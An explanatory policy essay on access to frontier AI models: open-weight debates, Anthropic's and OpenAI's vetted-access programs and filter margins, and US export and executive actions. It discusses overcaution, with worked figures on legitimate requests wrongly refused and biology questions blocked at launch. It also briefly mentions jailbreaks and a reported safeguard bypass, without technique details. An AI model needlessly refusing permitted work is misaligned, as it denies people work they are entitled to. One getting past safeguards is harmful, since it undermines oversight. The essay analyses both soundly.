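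Open weights also put pressure on prices. Patience (2026) observes in *Edition 15* that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Small firms benefit from this even if they never download one. But the benefit depends on somebody continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. The AI Frontiers essay concedes that perhaps only companies with other profitable businesses will do so, and perhaps only for a time.

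The case for broad access supports different kinds of access for different people. A small company that builds an app on a model mostly needs hosted access at a fair price. A scientist who studies how models work inside needs the weights. A hospital's security team could use either, but hosted access works only if the host allows the work and the hospital may send its data offsite.

### The industry letter and its signatories

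These arguments appeared together in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies and organisations had signed it by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). At the time, Kimi K3 had just appeared and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026).

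The letter says that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition, give customers control and help defenders. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". It asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It doesn't ask any company to sell everyone hosted access to its strongest model, and the signatories do not promise to publish anything.

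That helps to explain how companies that sell closed models could sign it. OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models the same week. Meta also signed. In October, according to Patience, it published the weights of one model, Muse Spark Open, but kept those of its best model, Muse Wonder, private.

Most of the other signatories stand to gain from open weights, in ways that depend on what they sell.

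| Type of signatory | Examples | What open weights offer them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More users of AI, and so more demand for chips |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI | Models to host that they did not have to train |
| Buyers of AI | Uber, Spotify, Notion | Lower prices and the freedom to switch |
| Security companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Models that they can run and adapt themselves |
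| Open-model companies | Mistral, Reflection, Hugging Face | Freedom to publish or distribute their main product |
| Closed-model developers | Google, OpenAI | Freedom to publish lesser models alongside the ones they sell |

Nvidia has a further reason, which is that it wants to avoid depending on a few giant customers who could design their own chips, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen*. In keeping with that aim, it is paying $6 billion to license technology from the startup Poolside for an open-weight model, Tao (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*. In mid-November it was also discussing a $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a fellow signatory, according to 凤凰网's *英媒：黄仁勋离场打击美开放模型，利好Anthropic、OpenAI* (2026).

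The companies that warn about open weights have financial interests too. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from models that only they control, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that cheap open models could reduce their profits as both prepare to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics such as David Sacks, the presidential adviser, suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out.

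Amodei says that Anthropic has never sought a ban on open weights and that harmless open models are "a public good". He asks for controls on chips, action against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs at industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Testing would burden Anthropic too, and Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

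Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake, so the most informative statements are those that go against the speaker's interest. Amodei wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about attackers, although such a ban would have rid Anthropic of some of its cheapest competitors. The letter's signatories admitted that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. So both sides oppose a general ban and agree that publication is irreversible. The AI Frontiers essay would accept mandatory outside evaluations before release, which is close to what Amodei wants. It is harder to settle whether a government should be able to block the release of a model that does badly in those tests.

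## Vetted access programs run by AI companies

A company that hosts a dangerous model can give the public a version with strict filters and give a less restricted version to users it has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity and biology, so for now their staff settle much of the dispute over access by reviewing individual applications.

### One model on two sets of terms

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers check both requests and replies, and pass flagged requests to a weaker Opus model. At the June launch, Anthropic set them to flag cyberattacks, work in biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

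Anthropic gives approved users Mythos with the classifiers relaxed for their field and the others left on. An approved security team can analyse malware but meets the same biology filter as everyone else, and an approved biologist can design proteins but not exploits. Neither pays extra. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

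By default, Anthropic also stores everything that passes through either version for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. It promises not to train models on this material. Approved security users must normally accept that a person may read whatever the automated monitoring flags, although customers already exempt from storage can keep that exemption.

The filters have little effect on most work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to the safeguards. The gap was wider on a coding test of the previous version, for which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores of 55.8% and 60.9%. The filters are a much greater obstacle for people whose job is to attack networks with the owners' permission. In June, Anthropic reported that the classifiers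 kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive cyber skills.

### From invitation to application

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so organisations had shared the full amount equally. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

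On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect over 100 million people. The announcement does not name the organisations or say how many others had asked to join, but it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing, with about 200 members, was reaching at most one in a thousand of them.

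In August, Anthropic began offering some of the benefits of Mythos without giving customers direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background on a fixed task and return only the result, such as a suggested patch, so customers cannot ask the model for an exploit.

Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos. The Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, now includes it and has three tiers. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

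| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
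| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants need a paid or linked cloud account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds these images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Every applicant describes their work. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to certain security measures. For Red Team Access, these measures include background checks and company-controlled devices. The testing team must also prove its experience, for example with professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

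Approved users still face limits. All three tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails. Anthropic (2026) adds in a September letter that it will keep blocking ransomware development whatever a user's status. A security firm also needs separate approval for each service it sells to clients, and cannot yet get approval for a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves.

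Anthropic has a separate program for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program. It had enrolled only its first participants when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, but by the time version 5.2 launched in November, organisations could apply.

OpenAI's equivalent for security is Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that OpenAI was vetting researchers and organisations and giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to find bugs and analyse malware and attacks. For the life sciences, OpenAI has a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, and is building a programme that gives approved customers a less restricted version of its services. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that programme is limited to selected institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety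 and security controls before admitting them.

Anthropic's programme page gives no figures for applications, approvals or refusals, so outsiders can't tell what share of applicants the company turns away.

### Where to set the filter

For users without approval, the strictness of the filter determines which requests are answered. Harmless and harmful requests overlap, since a network administrator and a thief may both ask how to get past a login page. A company that blocks more doubtful requests stops more attackers but also refuses more legitimate users.

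Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls its "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic argues that a wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only slightly gets past the filter will unlock requests that were probably harmless.

In a hypothetical example, users send 100,000 requests about cybersecurity, of which 100 are harmful and the rest are legitimate.

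| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 1,998 (2%) | 9,990 (10%) |

Widening the margin stops nine more harmful requests but refuses 7,992 more legitimate ones, or 888 for each harmful request stopped. The wider margin is worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than 888 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. If each refusal wastes $5 of somebody's time, the break-even point is $4,440 of damage per harmful answer. A working exploit for a hospital's network would do far more damage than that, and a spam email template would do far less.

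Vetting would cut wrongful refusals from 9,990 to 3,996 if 60% of the legitimate requests refused under the wide margin came from security professionals and all of those professionals were approved. But if five of the 100 harmful requests came from people who lied on their applications or stole an approved account, those five would be answered, as would about one of the other 95. Six harmful requests would then succeed instead of one, undoing more than half of what the wider margin gained. The calculation leaves out monitoring and the limits that still apply to approved users. Anthropic presumably insists on both because of this risk.

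The other way to reduce wrongful refusals is to make the classifier more accurate. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the rules used to train the classifier, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the biology filter was sending about 85% fewer requests to the weaker model. Fable could now explain a patient's lab results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design were still off limits. In September, Anthropic also cut the cyber filter's interventions in its coding tool by about 60% per session. Part of that reduction came from a change in policy that let Fable look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them.

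The filter has become stricter too. In late June, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. It blocks that technique over 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary coding more often. Amazon's report included one exploit demonstration, and every other model Anthropic tested could produce it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. The extra refusals therefore probably added little safety, at least against that request.

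It is uncertain how much a wide margin stops in practice. Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders who were offered rewards spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic's announcements give percentage reductions but not the share of legitimate security requests that Fable refuses, so nobody outside the company can fill in the bottom row of the table with real numbers.

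### Who belongs in which tier

Three proposals offer more general rules for deciding who should get what.

"Differential access" is a strategy for giving defenders an advantage over attackers. A developer promotes access to low-risk capabilities, manages access to riskier ones, and denies the riskiest by default to all but a few defenders. The developer judges each defender by how much other people's security depends on them and whether they can use the tool safely, and sets a higher standard for more dangerous models.

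In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose sorting models by how safe their developers can show them to be. Anyone could still download most models. Above a certain level of risk, only researchers with credentials could download the weights, and others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. National AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

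The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model also starts from the model. Toh and Jain give each system a rating from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A fairly weak system can therefore reach the top tier if it works for long periods with authority to act on its own. A strong system can also reach it even if its developer describes it as a teaching aid, because a modest purpose never lowers the rating. The rule is cautious, but under it one badly measured rating can restrict a system that scores low on everything else.

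Whether three plausible applicants would get access depends on the scheme. The table compares the results under each scheme with those under Anthropic's current rules, assuming a model about as dangerous as Mythos.

| | Differential access | Özcan and colleagues | Toh and Jain | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent security researcher | Yes, with monitoring, unless access is denied by default | Perhaps, with credentials | Probably not | Yes, in the lowest tier |
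| Small hospital | Mostly through a supplier | No special provision | Probably not directly | Lowest tier, or through a supplier |
| Foreign power company | Yes, if it is secure enough | No special provision | Yes, if regulators cooperate | Probably the lowest tier, if Anthropic accepts its circumstances |

Independent researchers may find flaws that affect millions of people, but they have no employer to vouch for them. Differential access suits them best. One of its sample schemes would let many ethical hackers use AI to write exploits, under monitoring, to improve open-source software. Toh and Jain keep the top tier for vetted organisations. They make a separate allowance for auditors and red-teamers, but this seems to mean people who test the AI systems rather than other software. Anthropic takes a middle position. It lets independent researchers use Mythos to confirm that a flaw is real,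 but only organisations can get the tier that covers exploit development.

A small hospital matters to its patients but is usually bad at defending itself against cyberattacks. Differential access treats such places as a separate problem. Someone else could run the model for them, for example by attacking the hospital's network as a test and reporting what needs fixing. Anthropic's August products take much the same approach. The hospital could also apply for Defense Access itself, but from 15 December that will require a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, and rule out long-lived passwords for software. A technology company could meet these requirements easily, but a hospital with old machines may find them hard to meet. *Beyond the Binary* is of little help here because it is about who may hold model weights, which this hospital couldn't run.

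The foreign power company is the hardest case, because the harm from leaving it undefended is large and its own government may be part of the risk. Neither test in differential access mentions nationality. Toh and Jain would put critical infrastructure in the top tier, but national institutes would run the scheme only within their own borders. An American institute would therefore have to trust its foreign counterpart's judgement of the company. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their model needs this kind of cooperation.

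Anthropic has changed its rules on who gets access several times. In June it admitted organisations from more than 15 countries, but in September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The programme now accepts applications more widely. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for the top tier. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, also said that the company considers the laws an applicant operates under and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to share its access, so a well-run utility could be rejected because of its location.

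Differential access is the most useful of the three for a company that hosts a model, because only it ranks users in any detail. But it leaves the ranking to the developer, which has customers to please and competitors to worry about. Toh and Jain address this by giving the job to public bodies, but those bodies would need far more staff and technical skill than a company needs to review its own customers.

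### Choosing winners

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because a security firm with access to the best models may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match. For the two months after Mythos Preview appeared, organisations lobbied Anthropic to give them access.

Anthropic can reply that it chose Glasswing members by how many people an attack on them would hurt, and that since October any security team can apply. This answers much of the complaint about ordinary users, but it is less persuasive for companies that sell security products, because Anthropic sells one too. Its code scanner, Claude Security, has run on Mythos since 21 August, and the announcement that day described Mythos in partners' tools as "coming soon". In early October, Anthropic was still not reviewing applications for customer-facing products, although it has since opened applications for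 some defensive ones. Anthropic has a safety reason to go slowly, since each outside product gives attackers another way to reach the model, but it still has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to approve competitors' products.

Critics also say that vetting favours large institutions. At Anthropic this is truer of the upper tiers than of the lowest, which individuals can join. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can supply recent evidence of its work, but a tester who works alone cannot, however skilled. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. OpenAI's life-science programme is narrower because it requires an institution to sign a service agreement,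 which excludes unaffiliated biologists. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers and defends this as deliberately conservative.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that AI companies should rely on institutions to vouch for researchers, since universities already check theirs through hiring, training and ethics review. The proposal borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks verify each customer's identity and then watch for suspicious patterns. The two steps complement each other because an identity check cannot detect somebody who turns to misuse gradually, and monitoring cannot trace misuse to a person nobody has identified. Relying on institutions suits biology, where dangerous work usually needs a laboratory, better than cybersecurity, where a capable researcher may need only a laptop and may never have worked for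 an institution that could vouch for them.

Anthropic now lists the documents it wants from applicants, the security measures it requires and how long a decision should take. The complaint that companies publish no criteria is therefore out of date for Anthropic, though it was fair in April, when the company announced its partners without an application route for most other organisations. Anthropic still does not publish how it weighs the documents and security measures, and meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval. The October version of the programme page also gave five broad grounds on which Anthropic might refuse an organisation, including that it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, but the later version omits them. An applicant refused on one of those grounds would now find it harder to work out why. Anthropic has some reason to withhold details,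 since a full scoring guide would also help impostors, but that reason hardly applies to grounds it has already published.

### Appeals

Anthropic reviews its own decisions when applicants or users contest them. An applicant it refuses can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. An approved user whose legitimate work is still blocked can report the details through a false-positive form, and Anthropic's staff review the case. If someone appeals a failed identity check, Anthropic can look at Persona's records. The company also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

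A security researcher wrote in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI refused them access even though they had passed the identity check. Anthropic had approved them immediately. OpenAI's support staff told the researcher that there was no way to escalate the case. The researcher suspected a software bug, but applicants who get neither a reason nor a second review cannot tell whether they were refused because of a bug or a judgement about them. One complaint does not show how common the problem is.

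The simplest improvement would be to give refused applicants a reason and let someone outside the company hear disputes. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might, in the medium term, be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals. For now, the US government has the clearest role of any outsider in Anthropic's decisions, as it helps review every applicant for the top tier.

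## Government permission in the United States

From 12 June to 1 July 2026, the US government kept the public from using Anthropic's two newest models. During the same period, it asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. Critics called this licensing, but the White House denies that it approves the release of AI models.

Who is right depends on what counts as licensing. A licensing rule meets three conditions:

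1. It covers a defined class of models.
2. It forbids their release or use until an authority approves them.
3. It penalises anyone who goes ahead without approval.

Most countries regulate medicines this way. A company may not sell a new drug without a regulator's approval, and it risks prosecution if it does. If a government restricts one product without defining the class it belongs to, other companies can't tell whether theirs will be next. If it defines a class and tests the products but cannot forbid their sale, a company can release one that fails. Companies can also ignore a ban that carries no penalty.

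### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with models that have advanced cyber abilities and calls them "covered frontier models". Officials develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold for coverage. Because the threshold concerns only cyber ability, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

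The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order's period of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out. Many people understood it as a review before public release, and O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes it that way. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have exclusive access, so the government and a developer could restrict a model to a few partners indefinitely. The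 framework is voluntary, so the developer would have to agree. The Just Security essay argues that the largest companies might well do so, because official status as partners would help them keep out smaller competitors.

Another part of the order is meant to widen access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". These organisations may struggle to qualify for a company's own vetting programme.

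The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials keep the powers they have under other laws, however, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export order

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied "until further notice" and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it shut both models down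 worldwide.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

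The government acted after it learned of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later found that weaker models could produce the same results, which suggests that the bypass added little risk. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when the problem was raised. Anthropic may have judged the flaw correctly and still handled the government's concerns badly.

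On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem voluntarily, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. The last question matters a great deal to developers, who can at least find out what an ordinary licensing test requires if they fail it.

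Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 remained restricted, even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, whereas the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

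The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass. It also made several commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing.
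- It would tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It would help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The first of these resembles what the executive order had invited companies to do voluntarily. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years before the export order, but it made the new commitments while two of its main products were restricted.

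The government remained involved after the formal controls ended. On 30 June, only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to add the other members of Project Glasswing, but it said that it was still coordinating with the government on their access.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

American export law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use them. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", because the law treats it as sending the technology to that person's home country. An American company may therefore need a licence to give a foreign engineer in Texas the plans for a controlled chip.

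The June letter treated access to Fable 5 as a release of the model, although users receive only its answers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes this as new in two ways. First, if the letter treats the models themselves as controlled technology, the Commerce Department had never before done so for anything other than a model's weights or source code. Second, in three advisory opinions that were still on its website, the department had consistently held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

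Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument in more detail. In 2016 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to it, does not necessarily "release" the technology behind it. On that reading, giving somebody a copy of the weights probably counts as a release, but answering their questions does not.

According to the essay, the department is likely to reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But under existing export rules, a company that gives a foreign national in the United States a program in object code, the form that a computer runs, has not made a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work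 out the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every answer one. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to bar an individual foreigner from using the model.

Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's answer might itself be technology if it contains information that somebody needs to develop a controlled item. The provider has plainly released that answer to the user. This theory might work for some answers, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that they would help to build.

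The letter cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the restriction easily. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe this provision requires. The other provision concerns exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis to worry about those services. But that worry cannot easily justify restricting every foreigner, including those from allied countries.

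Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau does not yet have this power. The bill is weak evidence of that, because legislators sometimes propose laws to confirm powers an agency already claims. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence, since they are the department's own interpretation of the rules.

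If the department is right, it could require a licence before foreigners use almost any AI service hosted by an American company. Mayer Brown warns that this requirement could cover both cloud products that look for software flaws and the work of foreign employees who help run AI systems.

The bureau's November rule on rented chips controls the supply of computing power, not the use of hosted models, so it does not settle the question. A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech might have settled it. The American company, which had developers in Canada, was building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage legal cases, and it lost access when Anthropic shut the model down. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covered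 access to cloud-hosted models, and that the model and its answers might be "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some government controls.

Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. The case ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful, so the government can try the same legal theory again. The timing may favour the government again, because a three-week restriction can cause harm and end before a judge rules.

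### The first release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company had shown the government the model and its launch plans, and officials had asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to make the model generally available that day. The company described the limited release as temporary and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

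On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

It is less clear how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, but O'Brien reported that only customers the administration had approved could access the model. A July CNBC report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White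 House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

These accounts may be compatible. Officials can influence who gets a model early without formally approving its release, and the executive order invites them to help choose those users. But a security company left off the list cannot use the model, whether officials formally approve its release or only influence who gets it early.

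### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, at a closed meeting, officials showed it to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

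Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meeting. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that the framework covers only closed models for now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models. According to 高, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, and the White House had not put any single official in charge.

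Developers who were not invited to the preview could not read rules that might one day apply to them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. A new company does not know how to prepare for a government review, while its largest competitors have read the procedure and can discuss it with the officials who wrote it.

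The White House still had not released the framework a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, for example, because its AI Security Institute tests American models.

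Officials can reasonably keep the test questions secret. Developers who knew exactly how officials would test a model could train it to score below the threshold, and the tests themselves might reveal how to attack government systems. These risks don't justify hiding how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a developer can challenge it.

### Licensing in practice

None of the American measures, taken alone, clearly meets all three conditions for licensing.

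| | Defined class of models | Ban until approval | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Yes, with a classified threshold | No | No |
| Export letter, 12 June | No, two named models | Yes, for foreign nationals | Criminal and civil |
| Request to OpenAI, 26 June | No, one new release | No, but OpenAI complied | None announced |
| Framework, August | Reportedly closed models only | Officially voluntary | Not published |

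The Center for American Progress argues that the measures still amount to licensing. The executive order identifies the models, officials ask companies to wait, and the treatment of Anthropic shows what can happen to a company that displeases the government. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request on 26 June, but it had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best products off the market. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk.

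Conner wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the Lawfare one, so their judgements are not independent. But people with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation is a think tank that generally favours technology and light regulation. Its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the executive order as the start of an involuntary approval system when Trump signed it. Its author took the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

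The administration's answer is that the order, by its own wording, does not create a licence, and that the framework is voluntary. It can also point to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, in which Duball reports that the United States will stick to self-regulation. On 30 September he described a "morally binding" pledge, without the force of law, in which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised stronger internal controls and independent audits.

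The administration's supporters also offer a reason for its intervention. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for coming to Washington in April and describing Mythos as, in Sacks's words, a "cyber weapon". A government can hardly be expected to do nothing when a developer describes its own model that way. That may justify the intervention, but a restriction can be a licence even if it is justified.

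The disagreement is largely about what would happen to a company that refused. In June the government showed that it was willing to use export law against a developer, and a threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful. A company might win in court, but it could lose months of sales first, and by then its competitors would probably have released better models. But nobody has shown that the government punished Anthropic for refusing to join a voluntary programme. The framework did not exist yet, and the administration's stated complaint was about a particular security problem. Anthropic was also already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, so its treatment is a poor guide to how the government would treat a company on better terms with it.

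Licensing fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, except that it applied to only one company. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case because OpenAI had a strong incentive to comply but no known legal duty. There is weaker evidence that a standing approval system now covers every frontier model. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on public sale in November even though it had rated the model's cyber ability Critical. If the government reviewed that release, it did not prevent the sale. Outsiders would need to know what officials asked OpenAI to do beforehand, and whether it could have declined, to judge whether companies are free to refuse.

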